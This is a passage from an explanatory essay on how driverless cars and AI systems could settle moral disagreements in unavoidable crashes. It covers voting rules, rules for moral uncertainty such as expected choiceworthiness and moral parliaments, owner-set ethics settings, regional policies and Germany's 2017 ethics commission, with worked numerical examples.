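Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make aggregation an explicit step, so that people can see and criticise the rule. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a published voting rule combines the rankings, and developers train the reward model on the result. In another, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then use it to simulate a representative sample of the people affected and combine their predicted ratings. For cars, the second proposal could correct for the overrepresentation of young men in the Moral Machine data. But it would also attribute simulated opinions to people who never took part, and the predictions would probably be least reliable for the groups with the fewest real respondents.

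Newer methods try to avoid reducing the population to one set of scores. One chooses a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the available options such that no other set would be preferred to it on average. For the lane-keepers, life-counters and passenger-protectors, whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the car would brake, hit the wall or mount the pavement with equal probability. Halpern and colleagues report that, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons, this one comes close to the smallest possible worst-case loss in average welfare. But the lottery spreads the probability only when majorities conflict. If one option beats every other by 70 to 30, the car always takes it, and the 30 percent never get an option they prefer.

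Another approach is to train several reward models. Developers usually sort people into clusters, by demographics or by their answers, and fit a model to each cluster. Clustering works better for chatbots than for the Moral Machine's countries, because the country averages differ much less than the people within each country do. In 2025, Halpern and several of his co-authors proposed a method that needs no clusters. It looks for a small collection of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the split among respondents. If people divide 70 to 30 on a comparison, models with about 30 percent of the total weight should score the minority's choice higher.

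A car could use the collection by drawing one model at random in each emergency, with probabilities set by the weights. This would give each side of a dispute roughly proportional influence, as random dictatorship does. The results would be steadier than if the car copied a random individual, because each model is fitted to many people's answers. A minority too small to affect the fit might still have no model that represents it. Chatbot developers can match each user with the model that suits her best, but a pedestrian can't choose the model used by a car she encounters.

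## Decision rules for a designer unsure which moral theory is right

A designer can give weight to moral theories according to how likely she thinks each one is to be true, rather than giving weight to people, as voting rules and learned models do. This is a way of acting under moral uncertainty, which means having some credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in several conflicting moral theories. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied this approach to driverless cars in *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017). Others would build the uncertainty into the machine itself, because philosophers show no sign of agreeing on one theory to program.

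Baum and Slavkovik distinguish uncertainty aggregation, which combines moral theories when a designer is unsure which is right, from social aggregation, which combines different people's judgements. The two need different justifications. A group that makes up 30 percent of the population has a claim to some influence because its members will live with the result, whereas a theory should get 30 percent of the weight only if there is about a 30 percent chance that it is right.

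### Four rules and one crash

Suppose a driverless car can either stay in its lane and hit several pedestrians, or swerve, which would save most of them but endanger someone on the pavement. The designer has a credence of 0.5 in a harm-minimising theory, 0.3 in a rights-based theory that condemns steering at a bystander, and 0.2 in a theory on which the two actions are equally good. She scores each action's "choiceworthiness", the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it, and gives staying in the lane a score of 0.

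| | Harm-minimising (0.5) | Rights-based (0.3) | Indifferent (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve | +4 | −10 | 0 |

The simplest rule is to follow the most credible theory, so the car swerves. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this rule depends on how finely someone divides the theories. The designer might realise her harm-minimising theory is two theories, one that counts only deaths and one that also counts injuries. If she gives each of them 0.25, the rights-based theory becomes the most credible and the car stays in its lane, even though she is just as confident as before that swerving is right.

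The designer could avoid this problem by choosing the action most likely to be permissible. Theories that permit swerving have a total credence of 0.7, and theories that permit staying have a total of 0.5, so the car swerves however she divides the theories. But this rule ignores how wrong each action might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the danger with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug.

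MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should handle uncertainty about morality as they handle uncertainty about facts. When the theories' scores are comparable, their rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The designer multiplies each theory's score for an option by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Swerving gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −1 and staying in the lane gets 0, so the car stays in its lane.

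Bostrom (2009) proposed a fourth approach, the moral parliament, in *Moral uncertainty*. The designer imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, here 50, 30 and 20. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the car does what they decide.

### Comparing scores across theories

Under expected choiceworthiness, the car stayed in its lane only because the designer set the rights-based score for swerving at −10. If she had set it at −5, swerving would have had an expected score of +0.5 and the car would have swerved. The decision changes at about −6.7. Moving the score from −10 to −5 changes only how large the rights-based theory's scores are relative to the other theory's, while what each theory recommends and how likely she thinks each is to be true stay the same.

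The theories don't supply this rate. A rights-based theory may imply that endangering two bystanders is twice as bad as endangering one, but scores of −5 and −10 express this just as well as −10 and −20.

One natural remedy is to find a judgment the theories share and use it to set a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues show how this can fail, using utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give two people of the same age nine more years each, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Both theories imply that saving both people is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one looks like a shared unit. If both are 16, that value is 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, an exchange rate of 9 to 1. If both are 64, the utilitarian value is still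 9 but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so the rate is about 17 to 1. Because the rate changes with the patients' ages, this method doesn't produce a single common unit.

MacAskill (2019) warns against moving straight from moral uncertainty to practical conclusions, partly because there are several reasonable ways to compare theories. A carmaker that wanted its cars to swerve could get that result by entering −5, and the calculation would look as rigorous as before. Publishing the range of exchange rates over which the verdict holds would be more honest.

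That range is wide for some choices. Suppose the car could also swerve partway, saving nearly as many pedestrians while putting the bystander in much less danger. If this option scores +3 on the harm-minimising theory and −1 on the rights-based one, its expected score is 1.2, the best of the three options. It would still be the best if the designer multiplied the rights-based scores by any number from about 0.19 to 5. But a designer who followed the most credible theory would never choose it, because neither of the theories that distinguish between the options ranks it first.

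### Normalising, voting and bargaining

When the verdict depends on the exchange rate, the designer can set the rate by normalising the scores, which means stretching or shrinking each theory's scale to a common standard. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option under every theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of spread, because they argue that this gives equally credible theories "equal say". Both methods choose the partial swerve when it is available.

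With only two options, though, normalising within the crash amounts to a vote weighted by credence. The two opposed theories each put the options the same distance apart, so a theory with credence 0.5 beats one with 0.3 whether the rights-based score was −10 or −10,000. The method loses the sensitivity to stakes that made expected choiceworthiness attractive. The designer can restore some of it by normalising over a wide range of decisions, so that a theory can give large scores to a few grave choices and small ones to the rest. She must then choose which decisions to include, and a list of mostly lane changes may produce a different exchange rate between the theories than a list of crashes.

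Some theories rank options without giving meaningful distances between them. On Kant's theory, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask by how much. For such theories they recommend a Borda count weighted by credence. In their example, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit.

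| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| A deontological theory | 0.31 | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Under the theory the judge finds most credible, she should convict an innocent man. The Borda count gives the retrial 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. This fits the view that she should prefer the retrial because it is at least second best on every theory.

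The Borda count does worse when the distances between options are known. In the crash with three options, the full swerve gets 1.2 points, the partial swerve 1.0 and staying 0.8. The car therefore makes the full swerve, even though on the rights-based theory the step from a partial to a full swerve is nine times as bad as the step from staying to a partial one. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, also objects that the count seems to introduce distances into theories that have none, since it treats every step in a ranking as equal.

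Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and apply John Nash's bargaining solution, a standard one in economics. Each theory's gain is measured from a "disagreement point", which represents what would happen if the parties failed to agree. The solution is the option or lottery with the highest product of these gains, each raised to the power of the credence in that theory.

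Suppose the car can only stay or swerve, and the disagreement point is the worst available outcome on each theory. Neither option improves on that point for the indifferent theory, so the designer can leave it out. If the car swerves with probability p, the product is (4p)^0.5 × (10(1 − p))^0.3. It is highest when p is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. Changing the 10 to a 5 shrinks every product by the same factor, so the best value of p stays the same and the exchange rate no longer matters.

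The result now depends instead on the disagreement point, which is what happens if there is no agreement. Real negotiators can find out what will happen if talks fail, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact that settles the disagreement point. If the designer decides that the car would stay in its lane without agreement, every swerve is a loss on the rights-based theory, so the car stays in its lane even when the partial swerve is available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

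| Rule | Stay or swerve | With a partial swerve available |
|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | Swerve | Full swerve |
| Expected choiceworthiness, original scores | Stay | Partial swerve |
| Expected choiceworthiness, rights-based scores halved | Swerve | Partial swerve |
| Either normalisation, within the crash | Swerve | Partial swerve |
| Weighted Borda count | Swerve | Full swerve |
| Bargaining from each theory's worst outcome | Swerve 62.5% of the time | Partial swerve |
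| Bargaining from staying in lane | Stay | Stay |

### How a moral parliament would decide

A parliament combines bargaining with voting. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest that the delegates should negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This resembles random dictatorship, except that the delegates can first agree on a compromise.

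If the 20 indifferent delegates split evenly, a full swerve has a 60 percent chance of winning. The harm-minimising delegates value that lottery at 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and a partial swerve at 3. The rights-based delegates value the lottery at −6 and the partial swerve at −1. Both groups do better by agreeing on the partial swerve. Each group judges the options on its own scale, so nobody has to compare scores across theories.

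Newberry and Ord would then let the option with the most votes win, while the delegates still believe that a lottery will decide. This keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk that an option with almost no support wins. They accept that real politicians would notice the trick, so the method wouldn't work for a company that asked its staff to act as the delegates.

Without the partial swerve, the result depends on what else the parliament is deciding. The indifferent delegates can trade their votes, and if the rights-based delegates win all 20 by offering support on another matter, the vote is tied at 50 to 50. Delegates can't make such trades if the parliament settles one manoeuvre at a time. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this approach can also produce majority cycles and a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series. Settling everything at once solves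 these problems but is far too complicated for a person planning a life. It's more manageable for a designer, who has to write a whole driving policy anyway. The harm-minimising delegates might give up swerving towards bystanders in return for lower speeds near crosswalks, which could save more lives across a fleet.

Newberry and Ord also see an advantage in the parliament's ability to choose compromises that expected choiceworthiness never would, but this advantage is doubtful. Suppose the partial swerve scored only +1.5 on the harm-minimising theory and −6 on the rights-based one. No exchange rate between the theories would make it the best option. If the parliament chose it anyway, both sides would do worse than if they had tossed a coin between staying and a full swerve, which would score +2 and −5.

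The AI Safety Book's *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that AI systems could simulate a parliament of "important moral views or stakeholders". A designer should treat moral views and stakeholders separately. Cyclists should have seats because the car can hurt them, whichever moral theory is true, so their share of seats should not depend on how credible their opinions are.

### Whether expert opinion can supply the credences

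All these rules require credences in moral theories, and a designer who uses her own counts only her own views. She might prefer to survey ethicists and give a theory a credence of 0.3 if 30 percent of them hold it. MacAskill and colleagues largely leave open what credences people should have and how much they should revise them when others disagree. But they treat other thinkers' views as evidence. For example, they think it would be overconfident to give almost no credence to absolute moral prohibitions when Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have defended them.

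Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask how much people should revise their views when someone equally capable disagrees. In a standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill and get different answers. Conciliationists think both should become much less confident, because neither has a reason to trust her own answer over her friend's. Defenders of "steadfast" views reply that the friend who calculated correctly may be entitled to keep her answer, because the figures support it. A designer who disagrees with most ethicists should therefore move a long way towards them if conciliationists are right, whereas on a steadfast view, how far she should move depends on how good her reasons are.

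Reliability is easier to judge in the restaurant example than in ethics because anyone can check the friends' past sums. Nobody has a list of crash dilemmas with the correct answers, so nobody can show that ethicists solve them more reliably than engineers. The evidence that question order and wording sway philosophers about as much as other academics is a reason for caution about deferring to ethicists.

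Even if ethicists are reliable, a designer should not treat the share who hold a view as the probability that it is right. For example, an undecided designer who learns that 60 of 100 ethicists favour swerving should not conclude that swerving has a 60% chance of being right.

- If each of them independently has a 51 percent chance of being right, the odds that swerving is right are (0.51/0.49)^20, or about 2.2 to 1. Her credence should be about 0.69.
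- If each has a 60 percent chance, the odds are (0.6/0.4)^20, more than 3,000 to 1, and she should be almost certain.
- If the 100 belong to five schools of 20 whose members all repeat their teacher's view, she has only five independent opinions, three for swerving and two against. With teachers who are right 60 percent of the time, her credence should be 0.6.

The same headcount of ethicists can support anything from mild confidence to near certainty, depending on how reliable and independent they are, and a survey of their opinions doesn't measure either.

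The choice of experts can distort the count further. If 30 percent of ethicists are harm-minimisers but they answer a carmaker's invitation twice as often as the others, they will make up about 46 percent of the panel. Errors of this size can change what the car does. In the two-option crash with the original scores, moving 0.15 of credence from the rights-based theory to the harm-minimising one raises the expected score of swerving from −1 to +1.1. A random sample of the profession can correct for differences in who answers the invitation, but not for the fact that people who find crash dilemmas pointless are unlikely to specialise in them.

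The PhilPapers Survey's roughly even split between the three main families of moral theory would suggest roughly equal credences, but it doesn't provide scores for how bad a swerve is under each of them.

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, draw moral views from society instead of from experts. They use a statistical model to sort people into a small number of classes with distinct moral preferences, and treat each class's preferences as one of the views a machine is uncertain between. In a summary published by TU Delft, they ask whether an AI in charge of transport policy would choose differently if it had such a model. This is a practical way to get both weights and scores from data. But if a class contains 30 percent of the public, it takes a further argument to show that its view has a 30 percent chance of being right. Without that argument, the designer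 should defend the method only as a way of counting how many people hold each view.

### When an unlikely theory has extreme stakes

Expected choiceworthiness can make the choice depend on a theory the designer hardly believes. Suppose she moves 0.01 of her credence from the indifferent theory to an absolutist one that gives any swerve towards a bystander a score of −1,000. The expected score of the partial swerve falls from 1.2 to −8.8, so the car stays in its lane. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, traces it to expected value theory, the ordinary method for decisions under factual uncertainty, under which tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes can also determine the choice.

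If an absolutist theory gives a forbidden act a score of minus infinity, any credence above zero in that theory is enough to rule the act out. The prohibition would also extend to ordinary driving, because every left turn carries some chance of killing someone, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite wrong is infinitely bad. If the designer also gives some credence to an opposite theory, on which failing to save the pedestrians is infinitely wrong, the calculation gives no answer.

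MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution to the factual version of the problem, and that whatever solves it will probably solve the moral version too. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as only ranking options, without measuring how much better one is than another, so that a weighted Borda count can limit these theories' influence. Another reply is that the designer could change the exchange rate by assuming that the two theories agree about how wrong it is to steer at someone, rather than about the value of saving a life. Saving lives would then matter enormously on the harm-minimising theory, which would usually prevail because the designer has much more credence in it.

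Another remedy is to cap how much can be at stake on any theory. MacAskill and colleagues warn that caps produce strange advice when a decision comes close to them. In a parliament, the absolutist theory has one delegate in a hundred, however extreme its scores are. Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost inevitably leads to either inconsistency between choices or too much caution about chances of very good outcomes. For a carmaker, some inconsistency seems better than grounding the whole fleet because of a theory with a credence of 0.01.

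### Deferring or randomising when theories nearly tie

If the rights-based score is close to −6.7, staying and swerving have almost the same expected choiceworthiness, and the designer's credences and scores are too rough to settle which is better. The choice still matters a great deal on both of the opposed theories.

The designer could wait and learn more. If she could find out which theory is true before choosing, she would have the car swerve only if the harm-minimising theory were true, and her expected score would be 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with about 0 if she has to choose now. Consultation cannot produce certainty, so waiting is worth at most 2 in each such crash. She has to weigh this against the harm of delaying the cars if they are safer than human drivers.

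Baum and Slavkovik note that a machine with no permissible option could ask a human or delay acting. A car about to hit someone can do neither, so any deferring has to happen before it goes on the road. The designer can also choose a default, such as braking in lane, for cases she can't resolve. Such a default is easy to explain but isn't neutral, as we saw with the bargaining rule when staying in lane was the disagreement point.

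Randomising never raises expected choiceworthiness above that of the better option. If staying scores 0 and swerving −1, any lottery between them scores in between, and if the two options tie, a lottery scores the same as both. The case for randomising is stronger under bargaining, where the solution was the lottery with a 62.5 percent chance of swerving. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) points out that a designer is deciding how many cars will handle hundreds or thousands of similar crashes, which it calls a compound decision. Over 1,000 such crashes, the lottery would make about 625 cars swerve, so the designer could be fairly sure of avoiding the worst result on either theory. But if the rights-based theory is true, she will have wronged about 625 bystanders, and hedging would be a poor justification for that.

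Changing how the car drives before an emergency is often a better hedge. Driving more slowly past parked vans reduces expected harm and creates fewer situations in which the car might steer at a bystander, so it does better under both opposing theories, whatever the exchange rate between them. The drawback is slower journeys, which the scores in this example don't include.

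## Letting the answer differ by person or place

Voting rules, learned models and rules for moral uncertainty usually produce a single policy for all cars. Designers could instead let each owner or country have the policy it prefers. Fewer people would then ride in cars whose policy they reject. But a car's policy also affects people outside it, who may have had no say in the owner's choice.

### A setting for each owner

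An ethics setting is an adjustable parameter that determines how a vehicle weighs its passengers against others. Jason Millar, who writes on the ethics of engineering, thinks the car's users should choose it. He imagines a man called Steve whose driverless car is nearing a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls at the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. Millar argues that the car is a "moral proxy" because it carries out a moral decision for whoever set it. If the manufacturer set it to protect Steve, but Steve thinks he ought to risk his life for a child, the manufacturer has overruled him on a decision about his own life. Millar compares this to medicine, where patients make their own end-of-life decisions.

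The argument is most persuasive when Steve wants to sacrifice himself. If he would rather the car hit the child, the medical comparison fails, because a patient who chooses the settings on her own heart implant doesn't endanger another patient.

Himmelreich argues, on more political grounds, that letting passengers set some of the driving parameters would respect reasonable pluralism. He thinks people should be free to put their own interests first to some extent, provided this is fair to others. That condition leaves open how far a setting may favour the passenger.

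*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control that would let passengers decide how the car weighs their lives against other people's. The simplest version has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode it does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimises deaths. A more precise version is a dial that gives a passenger's life a weight of x, between 0 and 1, and anyone else's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of dying and chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result.

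Suppose the dial is at 0.6, so the passenger counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian. Swerving gives the passenger a 0.5 chance of dying, and staying on course gives the pedestrian a 0.9 chance. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 0.7, the weighted risk of staying on course would fall to 0.28 and the car would not swerve. A car that counted both people equally would swerve in both cases.

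In general, the car endangers the pedestrian whenever the passenger's risk from swerving is more than (1 − x)/x times the pedestrian's risk from staying.

| Weight on passenger | Passenger's risk that outweighs a pedestrian's certain death |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No risk short of certain death |
| 0.6 | Above 67% |
| 0.95 | Above 5.3% |
| 0.99 | Above 1.0% |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept the extreme settings, and they leave each legal system to set a limit.

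The knob would also change who is legally responsible for a death. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity for people who cause harm to escape a serious danger that they didn't create and couldn't avoid any other way, provided the harm is proportionate. Contissa and colleagues think this could excuse a human driver who kills several pedestrians because swerving would have killed her. They think no jurisdiction would excuse a programmer who built the same response into a car, because he was never in danger himself. A passenger who chose egoistic mode has her own life at stake, so the defence might cover her. She might still owe compensation, and her insurance would probably cost more. The manufacturer would be liable if the knob allowed an illegal setting.

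Manufacturers would presumably welcome this arrangement, but courts have a reason to resist it. Part of the case for excusing a driver is that she is terrified and has only a second to act, but an owner adjusting a dial in her driveway is under no such pressure.

Some cars already have settings that can shift risk to others. Tesla's driver-assistance system has a profile called Mad Max, which the company says offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Some drivers reported that it could exceed speed limits. The American road-safety regulator asked Tesla for information and said that the human behind the wheel was fully responsible, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). Regulators couldn't say that about a car with no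 driver.

Tesla also limits which settings owners can change. Earlier versions of its FSD software let them choose a maximum speed, but the company's head of AI confirmed in August 2026 that this option would not return and called it an "anti-pattern", according to the Chinese news report *车主诉求被拒！特斯拉砍掉FSD最高速度设置* (快科技, 2026).

### Why self-protection can leave every owner worse off

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that owners would be better off with one mandatory setting, because a free choice would create a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse than if they had all cooperated. These invented figures show one owner's risk of dying, with 1.0 as her risk when every car is impartial:

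| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car protects its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Her car is impartial | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Her car protects her | 0.8 | 1.5 |

If the other cars are impartial, an owner who switches hers to self-protection cuts her risk from 1.0 to 0.8. If the other cars protect their owners, switching cuts it from 1.8 to 1.5. She switches either way, and so does everyone else, which leaves them all at 1.5 instead of 1.0. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Gogoll and Müller expect even owners who start with a moral setting to change it once they see selfish owners taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller propose a government standard requiring manufacturers to minimise harm to everyone affected.

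The result assumes, among other things, that self-protection raises the number of deaths and doesn't merely change who dies. *Autonomous cars*, a set of student slides (Pan, 2022), summarises Gogoll and Müller's own example, in which three people travel in two cars and the expected deaths are 1 under a mandatory setting and 1.5 under selfish ones. Those figures fit a crash in which one car carries one person, the other carries two, and only one car's occupants can survive. Impartial cars save the pair, so one person dies. If both cars protect their own occupants and each is equally likely to succeed, the average is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 deaths. But if each car carried one person, one person would die under either setting, so a mandate wouldn't reduce deaths.

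Another assumption is that owners care almost entirely about themselves. Suppose each self-protective car adds equally to every other owner's risk. An impartial owner's risk rises by 0.8 if all the others switch, so the first owner to switch adds a tiny fraction of 0.8 to each other person's risk, or about 0.8 in total, while lowering her own by 0.2. She would keep the impartial setting if she cared about other people's risk more than a quarter as much as her own. Once everyone else had switched, switching would lower her risk by 0.3 and add 0.7 to theirs, so she would have to care about 43 percent as much. That level of concern isn't extraordinary, but it may be hard to sustain for people who feel that others are exploiting them.

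The figures also rest on the assumption that self-protection benefits and harms the same people. Bracanović quotes a case by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which two companies' cars each prevent 80 of every 100 deaths. The remaining 20 deaths are ten passengers and ten pedestrians with one company's cars, but two passengers and 18 pedestrians with the other's. Someone who always rides and never walks gains from the second company's cars without sharing the added risk to pedestrians. The reason to forbid those cars would be fairness to pedestrians, since this isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

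### What buyers in Britain and Japan say they want

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues asked 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan which crash algorithm they would choose for a car they were buying. They then asked the same people to imagine having a young relative who would often be in the car, or often be on foot.

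| Choice of car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Saves pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Saves occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Saves occupants, if a young relative often rides in it | 57% | 40.2% |
| Saves pedestrians, if a young relative is often on foot | 50% | 74.3% |

Most respondents did not at first choose self-protection, contrary to what the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But many changed their answer when they thought about a child in the car. A knob that owners could set before each journey would make it easy to favour that child over other people's children on the pavement.

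Takaguchi and colleagues also argue that a choice of settings could save lives by persuading more people to buy driverless cars. Before the researchers mentioned crash algorithms, 74 percent of British and 82 percent of Japanese respondents said they were likely to buy one. Among the British, 47 percent would buy one if every car had to save its occupants, and 60 percent of the Japanese would if every car had to save pedestrians. The researchers conclude that the most people would buy driverless cars if they could choose their own setting.

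The comparison doesn't test this directly, because the first question didn't offer a choice of settings. People may have become less keen only because they had started thinking about crashes. A better clue is that about 77 percent of British respondents and 79 percent of Japanese respondents were willing to buy under at least one of the three mandatory settings. But they were imagining that all other cars would have the same setting, so some might not buy if their neighbours could choose self-protection.

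If offering a choice increases sales, the effect on safety could be large. Suppose a human-driven car has a risk of 10 on the earlier scale and an impartial car has a risk of 1, in line with the 90 percent reduction in accidents described in the survey. If half the population bought impartial cars under a mandate, the average risk would be 5.5. With a free choice, the average would be lower once 53 percent of people bought driverless cars, even if every buyer chose self-protection, with a risk of 1.5. This rough calculation leaves out the extra danger to pedestrians, but it suggests that getting people out of human-driven cars matters more at first than which setting they choose.

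This argument loses its force as human-driven cars disappear, and Takaguchi and colleagues themselves suggest that governments could start with personal settings and later impose a single setting on everyone. The argument also matters less for driverless taxis, whose operators choose the cars. Governments can also increase sales in other ways, such as subsidies. Julian Savulescu, one of Takaguchi's co-authors, had earlier argued against leaving the matter to the market, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021). He and his colleagues said there that governments could give reluctant buyers incentives or even coerce them.

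### Changing the weights at a border

Governments could each set a policy for their own roads instead of letting each owner choose. The British and Japanese answers seem to support this. If cars in each country used the algorithm that most buyers there preferred, and the two countries counted equally, about 51 percent of respondents would get their first choice, compared with about 40 percent under the best single algorithm for both countries, saving pedestrians. Regional policies therefore help, but about half the respondents would still get an algorithm they wouldn't have chosen.

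People within each country disagree widely on other measures too. When Takaguchi and colleagues offered respondents pairs of cars at different prices, 149 of the 346 Japanese respondents made choices that implied they preferred saving the most people to saving pedestrians. In the Moral Machine data, differences between countries were also smaller than differences between people in the same country. For everyday risks, Krügel and Uhl found very similar preferences in eight countries, so there may be little reason to vary the settings that matter most often by country.

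A car that changed its weights at a border could make strangely different choices in the same crash. Suppose one country sets the passenger's weight at 0.6 and its neighbour sets it at 0.5. In the earlier crash, where swerving gave the passenger a 0.5 chance of dying and staying gave the pedestrian a 0.7 chance, the car would endanger the pedestrian on one side of the border and its passenger on the other. But speed limits already change the danger to pedestrians at borders, and few people think that unjust. The choice of which country's weights apply to a visiting car matters more. If the car keeps the weights of the country where its owner registered it, pedestrians face a policy that their own government never approved. If it adopts the local weights, at least most of the pedestrians have some political influence over them, and passengers can learn the policy before they cross.

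Adopting local weights requires software that reliably follows local rules, and current systems can fail at much simpler tasks, such as obeying speed limits. In a Belgian road-safety group's tests around Brussels, Tesla's system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*).

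Local support doesn't make a policy fair either. Savulescu and colleagues point out that many people would probably favour compatriots over tourists if surveyed, and tourists have no vote on the policy even though it affects their safety.

### Whose consent a setting needs

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings because neither has the consent of the people it would sacrifice. He can reasonably assume that a delivery driver agrees to bring him a pizza in return for wages, but not that the driver agrees to be run over so that someone else's car avoids hitting a truck. He argues that a state also lacks this consent when it sacrifices one person for several, even if a majority votes for it. He also expects a mandatory setting to frighten people, as a law allowing doctors to kill one healthy patient for organs would. He therefore wants cars to have no rule for choosing between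 lives, though he accepts that an impartial mandatory setting would lead to fewer deaths.

His objection to self-protective settings is persuasive, but the objection to a mandatory setting is weaker. If everyone had to agree to every risk, nobody would be allowed to drive. If presumed consent is enough, a pedestrian who doesn't know which crash she might be in has a good reason to accept a rule that lowers her overall chance of dying, but no such reason to accept her neighbour's self-protective setting. A car without a rule for crashes still needs weights for ordinary driving, and these also affect who is likely to die.

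Respect for autonomy doesn't clearly favour the owner. Santoni de Sio and Fossa, in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, connect autonomy with self-determination, the good life and social deliberation. On that view, a pedestrian's autonomy includes a say in how cars may treat her.

A natural compromise is to let people choose freely when the choice mainly affects them and to limit choices that shift risk to others. Passengers could choose a scenic route, but they could not give their own lives a weight of 0.95. Designers could also limit the knob to settings from impartial to altruistic, so that nobody could gain by switching to self-protection. Steve could still choose to die for the child at the tunnel. In the survey, 69 percent of British buyers and about 82 percent of Japanese buyers initially chose an algorithm in that range.

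Even the altruistic setting affects people other than the owner who chooses it. If the owner's daughter is in the back seat, he is risking her life too. A car that always saved pedestrians would sacrifice four passengers for one pedestrian. Settings that sound harmless can also put others at risk. Gentler braking may lengthen the car's stopping distance, and a preference for quiet streets may send more traffic past a school. Higher insurance premiums for settings that shift risk onto others could discourage owners from choosing them, but rich owners could then pay for priority over pedestrians.

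A regulator could allow any setting that puts nobody outside the car at greater risk than a default setting would. Comfort and route choices would often pass this test, but settings in the upper half of the knob would not. The result also depends on the default. If the default is impartial, a car with a weight of 0.6 on its passenger puts pedestrians at greater risk. If the default gives pedestrians priority, as 55 percent of the Japanese respondents wanted for all cars, even an impartial car does so. Owners can't each choose their own default, because it determines how much risk other people must accept.

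## Committees, laws and public deliberation

Only a body with authority over everyone on the road can set a default that binds every car. Governments have tried to do this through expert committees, legislation and public consultation. These have settled some disagreements about driverless cars but have mostly left manufacturers to decide how to share out risk.

### A rule that Germany's commission could not finish

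In July 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission, which published 20 rules the following June in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Christoph Luetge, one of its members, points out in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that few countries, if any, had drawn up such a broad code before regulating the cars.

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. Its members included law professors, a philosopher, a bishop, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, and the heads of a motoring club and a federation of consumer organisations. No member represented a pedestrians' or cyclists' group. The commission heard outside experts and went on test drives, but it described no survey or public hearing.

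Many of its rules are uncontroversial. For example, cars should drive defensively, and should damage property or hurt an animal if that prevents injury to a person. Rule 9, about accidents that a car cannot avoid, is more difficult:

- Cars must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Programmers must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
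- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't.

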